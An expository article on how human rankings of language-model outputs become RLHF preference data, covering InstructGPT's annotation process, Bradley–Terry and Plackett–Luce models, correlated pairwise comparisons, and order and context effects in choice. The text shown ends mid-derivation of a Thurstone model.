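# Order effects and correlated comparisons in human rankings of AI outputs

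## How rankings of AI outputs become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. Developers collect several texts, called outputs, that a model produced in response to the same prompt, and ask people, called annotators, to judge which are better. A collection of these judgements is a preference dataset. Developers use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements by giving each output a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

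Reward-model training usually makes the simplifying assumption that each judgement that one output beats another is a separate piece of evidence and depends only on the two texts. But an annotator may produce dozens of these judgements by ranking one list in one sitting, after reading the outputs in a particular order. Comparisons from the same ranking are correlated, so they hold less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Order effects are a different problem, in which an output wins or loses because of when or where the annotator read it. How vulnerable a dataset is to either problem depends a good deal on the annotator's task.

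### One prompt, from the screen to the reward model

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, is still one of the best-documented cases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They selected the contractors using a test that partly measured how well each candidate's rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

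Suppose the prompt is "Write a story about a wise frog", an example from OpenAI's instructions to annotators. The annotator first judges each story by itself, giving it a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality and ticking boxes for particular faults, such as ignoring the instruction or containing violence. She then ranks all the stories from best to worst, and is encouraged to declare a tie where two seem about equally good. These stories are the choice set, and their number, K, ranged from 4 to 9. She has therefore read every story in some order and scored each one before she starts ranking.

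OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, a step statisticians call rank breaking, and trained the reward model on the pairs. K outputs make K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs make 6 and nine make 36. OpenAI dropped tied pairs. The training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and the rest from the annotators, so the rankings could yield anything from about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. OpenAI asked people to rank so many outputs at once for speed. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that pairs from one ranking were strongly correlated, and they kept each ranking's pairs together in training after a version with shuffled pairs overfitted.

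Annotators on the training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, whose judgements never entered the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on a pair. For roughly a quarter of pairs, a different annotator would have given the reward model the opposite label. Differences in taste and the difficulty of the task explain some of this disagreement. Tiredness and screen position may explain some too, but an agreement rate doesn't separate these causes. High agreement can also be misleading, because agreement rises if all the annotators favour the output at the top and see the same output there.

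People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same output in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the differences in the task were subtle, but the result suggests that not all disagreement between annotators reflects a difference in values.

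### Four ways to ask

Most projects ask for comparisons because people found it hard to give numerical scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments, people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

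In the simplest comparison, an annotator sees two outputs side by side. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary of a Reddit post was better than another. They usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs, but where they had enough repeated labels, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

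For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators judge each of 40,476 pairs of outputs, drawing on more than 6,400 people. Annotators chose among six levels, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other. The scale had no middle option, but annotators could flag pairs where neither output was valid. The researchers averaged the three labels closest to each other and rounded the result. They released pairs that scored zero but left them out of reward-model training.

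Some comparisons take far more work than others. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators had to read two long research reports in full, pick one, and write down the main reason. Each comparison still becomes one entry in a preference dataset, just as an easier one would.

In the best-of-K format, the annotator picks the best output from a larger set. Ziegler and colleagues used four outputs, reasoning that someone who has read a prompt may as well judge several answers to it. Agreement was low. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The hired annotators agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on one of these tasks and 46% on the other.

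Meta used the same format for its Community Alignment dataset, collected from 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). A winner among four beats the other three, so one choice can become three pairs, though the order of the three losers stays unknown. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an analysis of flattery in preference data, turns 3,144 choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs this way.

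This makes "number of comparisons" ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues report 233,319 comparisons in their dataset. The median annotator had 26 conversations of two to four turns each and made 67 comparisons, which is consistent only if each four-way choice counts as one comparison. Another team could describe the same data as roughly 700,000 pairs.

The outputs shown to annotators also limit what can be learned from their choices. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four outputs from current models in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained even one output that leaned towards traditional values. In the other sets, an annotator who wanted such an answer could not have shown it. For Community Alignment, they therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers.

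A full ranking, as in InstructGPT, produces the most pairs from one reading of the prompt, but the annotator also has to rank mediocre outputs that nobody would choose.

The last format is a slider or scale for each output. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to language models and rate up to four answers to their opening message by dragging a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but hid it, because the researchers worried that a visible number would influence later ratings. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce the burden on participants. The advantage of ratings is that a researcher can turn them into a ranking but cannot recover ratings from a ranking. But rating is more demanding than ranking, and one person's 70 may mean the same as another's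 50.

Some projects combine scoring and comparison. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each output alone on criteria such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the outputs side by side. The InstructGPT annotators followed a similar procedure. Scoring first is a sensible way to make annotators read carefully, but their scores may well influence the comparison that follows.

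### What is public about current practice

Open work still usually relies on pairwise comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and how easily they fit standard probability models. The extra detail in finer-grained ratings is often discarded. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a win or loss for training.

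Much less is known about commercial collection. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and a good share of the early batches discarded. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that the effect of small changes in the annotation screen is not well studied, a gap that matters for order effects.

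Many teams now train models without collecting new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, uses an existing open reward model and takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public preference dataset. Such reuse saves money, but any systematic error in a shared reward model affects everyone who builds on it.

The leading companies disclose little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and mentions that chats may enter training when users press the thumbs or feedback buttons. Neither document specifies how many outputs a worker sees, in what order, or for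 how long. It is unclear whether big laboratories still ask people to rank nine outputs at a time.

### From comparisons to scores

The rule that links judgements to scores is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

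Put differently, the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference of their scores. Suppose three frog stories A, B and C have scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Those values make $e^{r}$ equal to 4, 2 and 1, which keeps the arithmetic easy:

- A beats B with probability 4/(4+2) ≈ 0.67.
- A beats C with probability 4/(4+1) = 0.80.
- B beats C with probability 2/(2+1) ≈ 0.67.

An annotator ranks them A, B, C. OpenAI's training loss for InstructGPT takes the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed win and averages over the pairs, here (0.41 + 0.22 + 0.41)/3 ≈ 0.34. Training adjusts the reward model to lower this average, which raises winners' scores relative to losers'. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the finished scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

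The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to a whole ranking. It pictures the annotator choosing the best output, then the best of what remains, and so on to the end. With $r_i$ as the score of the output in place $i$,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

For the frog stories, A comes first with probability 4/(4+2+1) ≈ 0.57. B then beats C with probability 2/(2+1) ≈ 0.67. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.57 × 0.67 ≈ 0.38. If the annotator had only picked a winner, the calculation would need only the first step, which gives 0.57. Ziegler and colleagues used this one-step rule for their best-of-four choices.

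Multiplying the three Bradley–Terry probabilities, as if the pairs were separate judgements, gives 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.67 ≈ 0.36 instead. The small gap reflects the possibility that three separate judgements form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking can never contain. With these scores, separate judgements would form a circle in one direction or the other about 18% of the time.

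### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Training on pairs from a ranking as if they were independent Bradley–Terry comparisons needs five assumptions:

1. Once the scores are fixed, comparisons are independent of each other.
2. The position of an output on the screen does not matter.
3. What the annotator judged earlier does not matter.
4. The other outputs in the choice set do not matter to the preference between two of them.
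5. The annotator takes equal care from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and from the start of a session to its end.

Fitting Plackett–Luce to the whole ranking loosens the independence assumption, since each ranking then counts as one observation instead of several pairs. The other assumptions remain. In particular, both models assume Luce's choice axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. For example, story A is twice as likely as story B to come first both when C is present (4/7 against 2/7) and when C is absent (4/6 against 2/6).

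Judgements can stray from these assumptions in ways that are also familiar outside AI. A *position effect* is a change in judgement caused by where an output appears on the screen or in the list, as when a voter with no strong opinion ticks the first name on the ballot. A *sequence effect* is a change caused by what the annotator judged earlier or by how long the session has lasted. For example, a teacher may mark a decent essay harshly because the one before it was superb, or skim the last ten because they are tired.

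*Anchoring* occurs when an early item or number pulls later judgements towards it. For example, a buyer who has seen a high asking price tends to offer more for the same house. *Context dependence* occurs when the other outputs in the choice set change a person's preference between two outputs. Similarly, a shopper who would choose the cheaper of two bottles of wine may choose the more expensive one when a third, even more expensive bottle is available.

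The people who built these datasets knew about some of these effects. Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the order of outputs when they compared finished models, and Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's number to avoid anchoring. Boredom was possible at OpenAI, where 6 of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey agreed that the task was repetitive. Stiennon and colleagues went furthest. They worried about "labeler drift", a gradual change in annotators' standards, so they put the same kind of comparison (a baseline model's summary against a human-written one) into most batches. The share of wins stayed about level, within noise. That is decent evidence against a slow change in the whole workforce during the project, but a check between batches cannot detect an annotator who tires every afternoon and recovers by the next morning.

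## Statistical theory: how comparisons from one ranking depend on each other

Comparisons from a single ranking violate the independence assumption, however careful the annotator is. Once she has ranked story A above B and B above C, she has also ranked A above C, so the third comparison adds no information to the first two.

If an annotator judged the six pairs among four outputs separately, the results could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four outputs have only 4! = 24 possible rankings. The 36 pairs among nine outputs have about 69 billion possible patterns of wins, of which only 362,880 correspond to rankings. A choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂N bits of information, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.58 bits, compared with up to 6 for six independent comparisons. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.47 bits, compared with up to 36 for 36 independent comparisons.

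These figures are upper limits. If one story is obviously the best, everyone puts it first, and the developer learns little from its rank. Bits also measure how many different answers are possible, while a developer wants to know how precisely the answers measure quality, which depends on how correlated the pairwise comparisons are.

### How strong the correlation is

In the simplest case, an annotator puts equally good outputs in random order. If a comparison scores +1 when the first-named output wins and −1 when it loses, the correlation between two comparisons is the probability that their scores match minus the probability that they differ.

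- *A against B, and A against C.* A is the best of the three a third of the time and wins both. It is the worst a third of the time and loses both. Otherwise it wins one and loses one. The correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3.
- *A against B, and B against C.* Both score +1 only in the order A, B, C, and both score −1 only in the order C, B, A. Those are two of the six possible orders, so the correlation is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.
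- *A against B, and C against D.* The order of A and B reveals nothing about the order of C and D. The correlation is 0.

Now take A's win share, the fraction of its K−1 comparisons that it wins. If those comparisons were independent coin flips, the number of wins would have a variance of (K−1)/4. In a ranking, each comparison has a correlation of 1/3 with each of the other K−2, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{wins}) = \frac{K-1}{4}\left[1+\frac{K-2}{3}\right] = \frac{K-1}{4}\cdot\frac{K+1}{3}.$$

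The design effect, (K+1)/3, is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. It is 1.67 for four outputs and 3.33 for nine. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent comparisons. A's three comparisons in a ranking of four are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and its eight in a ranking of nine are equivalent to 2.4. This number stays below 3 for a list of any length.

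Suppose a team evaluates a model by placing one of its outputs in each of 1,000 rankings of nine. This produces 8,000 comparisons involving that model, but they provide only as much information as 2,400 independent ones. The standard error of the win rate is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the team treats all 8,000 comparisons as independent.

The same factor applies to the difference between two outputs' win counts. By that measure, all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth about 11 independent comparisons, and the six pairs from a ranking of four are worth 3.6. Ranking is still a good use of an annotator's time, since 11 separate comparisons would mean reading 22 texts instead of nine, but it saves much less reading than the number of pairs suggests.

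The correlation shrinks when the outputs differ in quality. If A has a score of 1 and B and C have scores of 0, A's comparisons with B and C have a correlation of 0.21 instead of 0.33. The design effects above are therefore most accurate for sets of similar outputs, which are common when one model writes all of them.

### What happens when one multiplies the pairs

As with the frog stories earlier, multiplying pair probabilities leaves some of the total on circular results, or cycles. With scores of 1, 0 and 0, A beats B and C with probability 0.731 each, and B against C is a coin flip. Each of the two possible cycles then has a probability of 0.731 × 0.5 × 0.269 ≈ 0.098, which makes about 0.197 in total. The other results are distorted too:

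| Result | Plackett–Luce | Product of pairs | Product without cycles, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (and A, C, B) | 0.288 each | 0.267 each | 0.333 each |
| B, A, C (and C, A, B) | 0.155 each | 0.098 each | 0.122 each |
| B, C, A (and C, B, A) | 0.057 each | 0.036 each | 0.045 each |
| Either cycle | 0 | 0.197 in total | 0 |

Deleting the cycles and rescaling the rest does not fix the problem, since A comes first 67% of the time in the last column but 58% of the time under Plackett–Luce. The product counts A's advantage over B and its advantage over C as separate findings, although both may come from one favourable impression of A.

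Cycles do occur when people judge pairs one at a time, and they can be informative. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of statistical methods, describes how engineers asked wiring experts which of two aircraft scenarios was riskier and used cycles to check each expert's reliability. The review also notes that cycles can be systematic if different qualities matter in different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B for its humour, B to C for its plot and C to A for its style. If she has to rank all three, she must resolve the conflict, and the ranking doesn't show the developer that it existed.

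### Where the dependence comes from

Some of the dependence comes from the ranking format itself, because judgements taken from a ranking are always transitive. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Even an annotator who ranked the outputs at random would produce correlations of plus or minus 1/3 between comparisons that share an output.

Misjudging a single output also makes comparisons from the same ranking depend on each other. If an annotator ranking nine stories misses the last paragraph of the best one and ranks that story last, she reverses 8 of the 36 pairwise labels. In a ranking of four, the same mistake reverses 3 of the 6. If a different annotator judged each pair, one person's mistake would reverse only one label.

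The Plackett–Luce model allows for errors of this kind. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that the model is equivalent to an annotator sorting outputs by her impressions of them. Each impression is the output's true score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The model draws the noise once per output, so an unlucky draw affects all K−1 of that output's comparisons. But the model fixes the typical size of the noise and assumes that an error about one output is unrelated to errors about the others.

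That last assumption fails when the annotator's state of mind on a prompt affects several of her comparisons. Suppose she decides that a story about a wise frog ought to be funny. She then puts funny story A above B and funny story C above D. These pairs have no output in common, so Plackett–Luce treats them as independent, yet one decision determined both. Adding more outputs to her ranking would not average out the effect of that decision, but asking another annotator might. Cattelan describes models that can represent this dependence by giving each judge a personal deviation for each object and allowing those deviations to be correlated.

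An annotator's mood doesn't change her ranking if it shifts her opinion of every story by the same amount. If she is irritable and thinks every story is a little worse, for example, the ranking stays the same because comparisons depend only on the differences between stories.

It is hard to say how much of the variation comes from differences between annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided the InstructGPT annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. So annotators have some lasting habits that a reward model picks up, though the gap is modest. The test cannot detect an annotator's decision that affects only one prompt.

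### Which pairs give the right scores

Under Plackett–Luce, a developer can split rankings into pairs and still get correct scores, even though the pairs are dependent. Using every pair is consistent, meaning that the estimated scores converge on the true values as data accumulate. This works because the chance that A finishes above B, anywhere in the ranking, is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is in the choice set. In the table above, A finishes above B in three of the six orders, with a combined probability of 0.288 + 0.288 + 0.155 = 0.731. Each pair is right on average, and the expected value of an average is the same whether or not its terms are independent. Dependence makes the estimated scores noisier but does not change the values they converge on.

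Keeping only neighbouring pairs (first against second, second against third and so on) would reduce the redundancy, but Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that this gives the right scores only if all the outputs are equally good. This is true even though those K−1 pairs determine the whole ranking.

The example with scores 1, 0 and 0 shows why. Keeping A and B only when they are neighbours discards the orders A, C, B and B, C, A. A wins the discarded contests about five times as often as it loses them, so the remaining record understates its lead. With unlimited data, each method of choosing pairs would settle on the following gap between A and B:

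| Pairs kept from each ranking | Estimated gap (true gap: 1) |
|---|---|
| All three pairs | 1.00 |
| The winner against each of the others | 1.00 |
| Neighbours only | 0.74 |
| Each of the others against the loser | 1.36 |
| The winner against the loser | 1.62 |

Keeping only the best and worst output in each ranking to get clean labels exaggerates the gap by more than half.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, worked out the general rule for Plackett–Luce. A developer may choose any places in the ranking, but must compare the output in each chosen place with every output below it, because each step of the model is a new choice among the outputs that remain. Both papers used a technique that matches observed win frequencies to predicted ones. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves the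 same condition for methods that multiply pair probabilities, which are closer to reward-model training.

If Plackett–Luce holds, analysts can safely split a best-of-four choice into three pairs, as in the analysis of Community Alignment, but they cannot safely split a choice of the worst output in the same way. This difference depends on the skew of the Gumbel noise. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia showed that if the noise is symmetric, as in a normal distribution, only the full set of pairs works, and the formula for each pair changes. Using all pairs is more cautious because it requires only that the formula for each pair be right.

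The guarantee also assumes that the ranking is complete. Khetan and Oh studied partial rankings, in which an annotator might name a favourite and a least favourite but leave the middle unordered. Extracting every available pair from such rankings and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. They fix this by finding the outputs whose position relative to every other output is known, and comparing each of these with everything below it.

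Because OpenAI dropped tied pairs, some of the InstructGPT rankings were in effect partial. Khetan and Oh's results do not quite cover this case, because they assume that the researcher decides in advance which parts of the ranking to leave open, whereas annotators declare ties when outputs seem close. Cattelan describes a model by Rao and Kupper in which a tie occurs whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. If equally good outputs tie about a quarter of the time under this model, dropping the ties turns a true score gap of 1 into an apparent gap of 1.23. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs still scores the better output higher, but it overestimates the gap.

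Experiments broadly agree with the theory. In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues found that using all pairs did at least as well as a standard method for fitting Plackett–Luce, while using only neighbours did worse. They also tested the methods on 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, judging each against a Plackett–Luce fit to all 5,000. Fitting Plackett–Luce directly did best, using all pairs came second, and the neighbours-only estimates did not converge to the benchmark. The benchmark favoured the direct fit, and the researchers believed that Plackett–Luce described sushi preferences poorly.

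### Fitting pairs or whole rankings

Instead of splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did, developers can fit a Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also lists this as an established approach. According to Lambert, the developers of Starling, an early family of open models, used a Plackett–Luce loss.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared fitting whole rankings with splitting them into pairs. They assumed that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text. Under these assumptions, they proved that both methods converge on the true weights and that fitting whole rankings eventually gives the smaller variance. In simulations with three features and 10 to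 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors, and the advantage was greater with nine outputs per ranking than with four.

For equally good outputs, one can work out how large the advantage is. With many rankings of the same K outputs, the variance of the estimated scores is proportional to

$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3K}\ \text{ for split pairs} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{K-1}{K-H_K}\ \text{ for whole rankings},$$

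where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. For four outputs these come to 1.67 and 1.57, so splitting raises the variance by about 6%. For nine outputs they come to 1.48 and 1.30, a rise of about 14%. Even for very long lists, the penalty never exceeds a third. A team could make up the difference at K = 9 by collecting 14% more rankings.

This helps explain why other work finds little difference between the methods. For complete rankings, *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) derives similar error guarantees for both. Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee is worse for whole rankings because its error bound grows with K in a way that the bound for split pairs does not, but they think this reflects a loose proof. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on reward learning from images, cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting was faster and performed better in practice.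 It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that favors whole rankings. When preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some probabilities can cause large changes in others, and Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley–Terry.

These efficiency results all assume that the model of the annotator is correct. If annotators rank the bottom half of a list carelessly, or if their preference between two outputs depends on the others in the list, the two methods generally converge to different scores, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the whole-ranking scores are closer to the truth. Errors from an incorrect model could easily outweigh a variance advantage of only 6% or 14%.

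### Why the usual standard errors are wrong

Statistical software normally calculates uncertainty for a Bradley–Terry model by assuming independent comparisons. After splitting, this produces standard errors that are too small. Zhu and colleagues give the correct variance for split rankings as

$$V = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

Here Σ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and G is the gradient of the loss summed over all pairs from one ranking. If the pairs were independent, the middle term would equal Σ and the formula would reduce to Σ⁻¹, which is what the software reports. Gradients from correlated pairs tend to point in the same direction, which enlarges the middle term. When the outputs are equally good, it grows by a factor of (K+1)/3, the design effect. A nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the true value about 87% of the time for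 rankings of four outputs and 72% of the time for rankings of nine.

*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes splitting a ranking into pairs as a quasi-likelihood, a deliberately simplified formula that ignores the dependence among the pairs. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) tells the analyst to "pretend" that the pairs are independent. This is acceptable for estimating scores, but the resulting error bars also assume independence.

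One way to avoid dependence between comparisons from the same ranking is to use only pairs that have no outputs in common. These pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) relies on this to test whether two populations have the same preferences. But a ranking of nine outputs provides only four such pairs, while all 36 pairs together carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

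Fitting whole rankings avoids the problem caused by splitting them into pairs, but the usual standard errors are correct only if the Plackett–Luce model is correct and the rankings are independent of each other. Gross misreadings and decisions such as "it ought to be funny" violate the model. The rankings are also not independent, because each annotator produces many of them. The InstructGPT training prompts average roughly 800 per contractor. Robust standard errors that treat all of an annotator's work as one unit can account for much of this.

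### The overfitting at OpenAI

The theory so far concerns models with a few adjustable numbers. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion, enough to memorise particular texts. Ouyang and colleagues report in the full version of their paper that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it matched its training labels increasingly well but predicted new comparisons less well.

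Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element, a single item in the group of examples used for each training update. The model scores each output once, and the loss is averaged over all the pairs. Nine outputs therefore require running nine texts through the model, instead of 72 for 36 separate pairs. They report that the reward model stopped overfitting and made much better predictions on held-out data, but they give no figures. The main text of the NeurIPS conference version mentions only computational efficiency as a reason for the method.

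Their explanation is repeated exposure. After shuffling, each output can contribute to K−1 updates, which is eight for a ranking of nine. One shuffled pass therefore resembled several ordinary ones, and the reward model already tended to overfit if it saw the data more than once. This explanation is plausible because most pairs have a single label. When one annotator's preference is the only evidence about two stories, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred story's score rises above the other's, however large the gap becomes. Every further update can widen a gap that may reflect one person's mistake. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) addresses a related problem, overfitting over several passes, by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that rarely seen comparisons change the scores less.

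The other possible explanation is overcounted evidence. Shuffling counts a ranking of nine outputs as 36 comparisons and a ranking of four as 6, although by the earlier calculation they are worth about 11 and 3.6 independent comparisons. The longer ranking therefore gets six times the influence of the shorter one, when roughly three times would be appropriate. OpenAI's fix also changed this weighting. It divides by the number of pairs, which gives every ranking the same total weight, arguably too little for the long ones.

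Repeated exposure seems to explain most of the effect better than overcounting does. If every ranking had the same length, overcounting would multiply the whole loss by a constant and leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. Overcounting could still matter when rankings vary in length, or by making the training data seem more certain than they are. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because seeing a text eight times does more harm when all eight labels carry the same misreading than when eight annotators each supply one label.

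Ouyang and colleagues did not separate the explanations, because their fix both reduced the number of updates per text and changed the weight of each ranking. A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate them. A team could keep the batches but weight every pair equally, which would restore the overcounting without the repeated updates. It could also shuffle the pairs but weight them so that each ranking counts the same, which would keep the repeated updates and remove the overcounting. Training on shuffled pairs from separate annotators, with each text appearing equally often, would then show how much of the harm comes from repeating one person's errors.

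## Choice theory: when the other outputs change the preference

Splitting a best-of-four choice into pairs is safe only if Luce's choice axiom holds. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom in 1959. For any two choice sets S and T that both contain outputs A and B, it requires

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)}.$$

A new output must therefore take votes from the existing ones in proportion to their current shares. If A and B split the vote 60–40 and a new output wins 20%, the axiom requires A to fall to 48% and B to 32%.

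### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample in 1960. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he used two recordings of the same piece of music, and that later writers used buses instead. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The town then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Nobody cares about the colour, so the two buses should be equally popular. The axiom also requires the car and the red bus to remain equally popular, so each option must get a third of the commuters. This implies that a third of the drivers would give up their cars because the town added a bus of a different colour. More plausibly, the car keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

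Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a text version, in which the outputs "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. They argue that preferences between texts cannot satisfy the axiom, because almost any text has others that are virtually equivalent to it.

Each commuter's tastes stay fixed in the bus example. The axiom fails for the town as a whole because the people who like one bus also like the other. A preference dataset pools many annotators, so it can violate the axiom even if every annotator has fixed tastes.

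### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Researchers in psychology and marketing have described three common violations. In the invented examples below, outputs A and B each get 50% of the votes before output C is added.

| Output added | Shares of A, B, C under Luce's axiom | Shares with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| C is a near-copy of B (similarity) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| C resembles B but is worse (attraction) | 49%, 49%, 2% | 43%, 55%, 2% |
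| C makes B the middle option (compromise) | 40%, 40%, 20% | 35%, 45%, 20% |

The *similarity effect* generalizes the bus example. A new option takes a disproportionate share from the options it resembles. If A is a funny story about a frog and B is a sad one, a second sad frog story mostly takes votes from B.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, discovered the *attraction effect*, which works in the opposite direction. Suppose A is the more accurate answer to a medical question and B is the clearer one. C is slightly less accurate and slightly less clear than B, but still clearer than A. Hardly anyone chooses C, but adding it raises B's share. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises an existing option's share. A population with fixed preferences always satisfies regularity, so an attraction effect means that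 adding C changed some people's preferences.

Huber and his co-authors gave 153 business students choices in six product categories, such as cars and beers. Each option was described by two attributes, and the options included one that was inferior to another. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the inferior option. Its presence had raised the share of the option that beat it from 53% to 56%. The researchers attributed the small effect to students repeating their earlier choices, and comparisons between different groups of students showed a larger effect. For example, one car won 44% of choices without the inferior option and 66% with it.

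Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, described the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains by becoming the middle one. Suppose people are choosing between A, a two-sentence answer, and B, a paragraph, and we add C, a full page. B may lose some votes to C, but its share relative to A rises. The similarity effect would instead lower B's share relative to A, since C is more like B.

Simonson's explanation is that undecided people look for a reason to choose an option, such as that it clearly beats another or falls in the middle. In his experiments, both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Annotators who have to write down a reason may be similarly affected.

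The attraction effect may not carry over well to text. It is most reliable when people see options described by a few numbers, and it usually disappears when they taste the drinks or see photographs of the hotel rooms they are choosing between. Reading a story is closer to tasting a drink than to comparing numbers. InstructGPT's annotators may be an exception, because they scored every output before ranking them.

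### Why near-copies can produce decisive votes

Similarity also matters when an annotator sees only two outputs. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 in which an output's appeal at a given moment is its score plus normally distributed noise, $U_A = s_A + \varepsilon_A$. Let the noise have variance σ² for every output, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise for A and the noise for B. The annotator chooses A if $U_A - U_B$ is positive. This difference has mean $s_A - s_B$ and variance

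$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

so the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ordinary pairs have a correlation of ρ₀, then a pair with correlation ρ behaves as if its score gap were multiplied by

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}.$$

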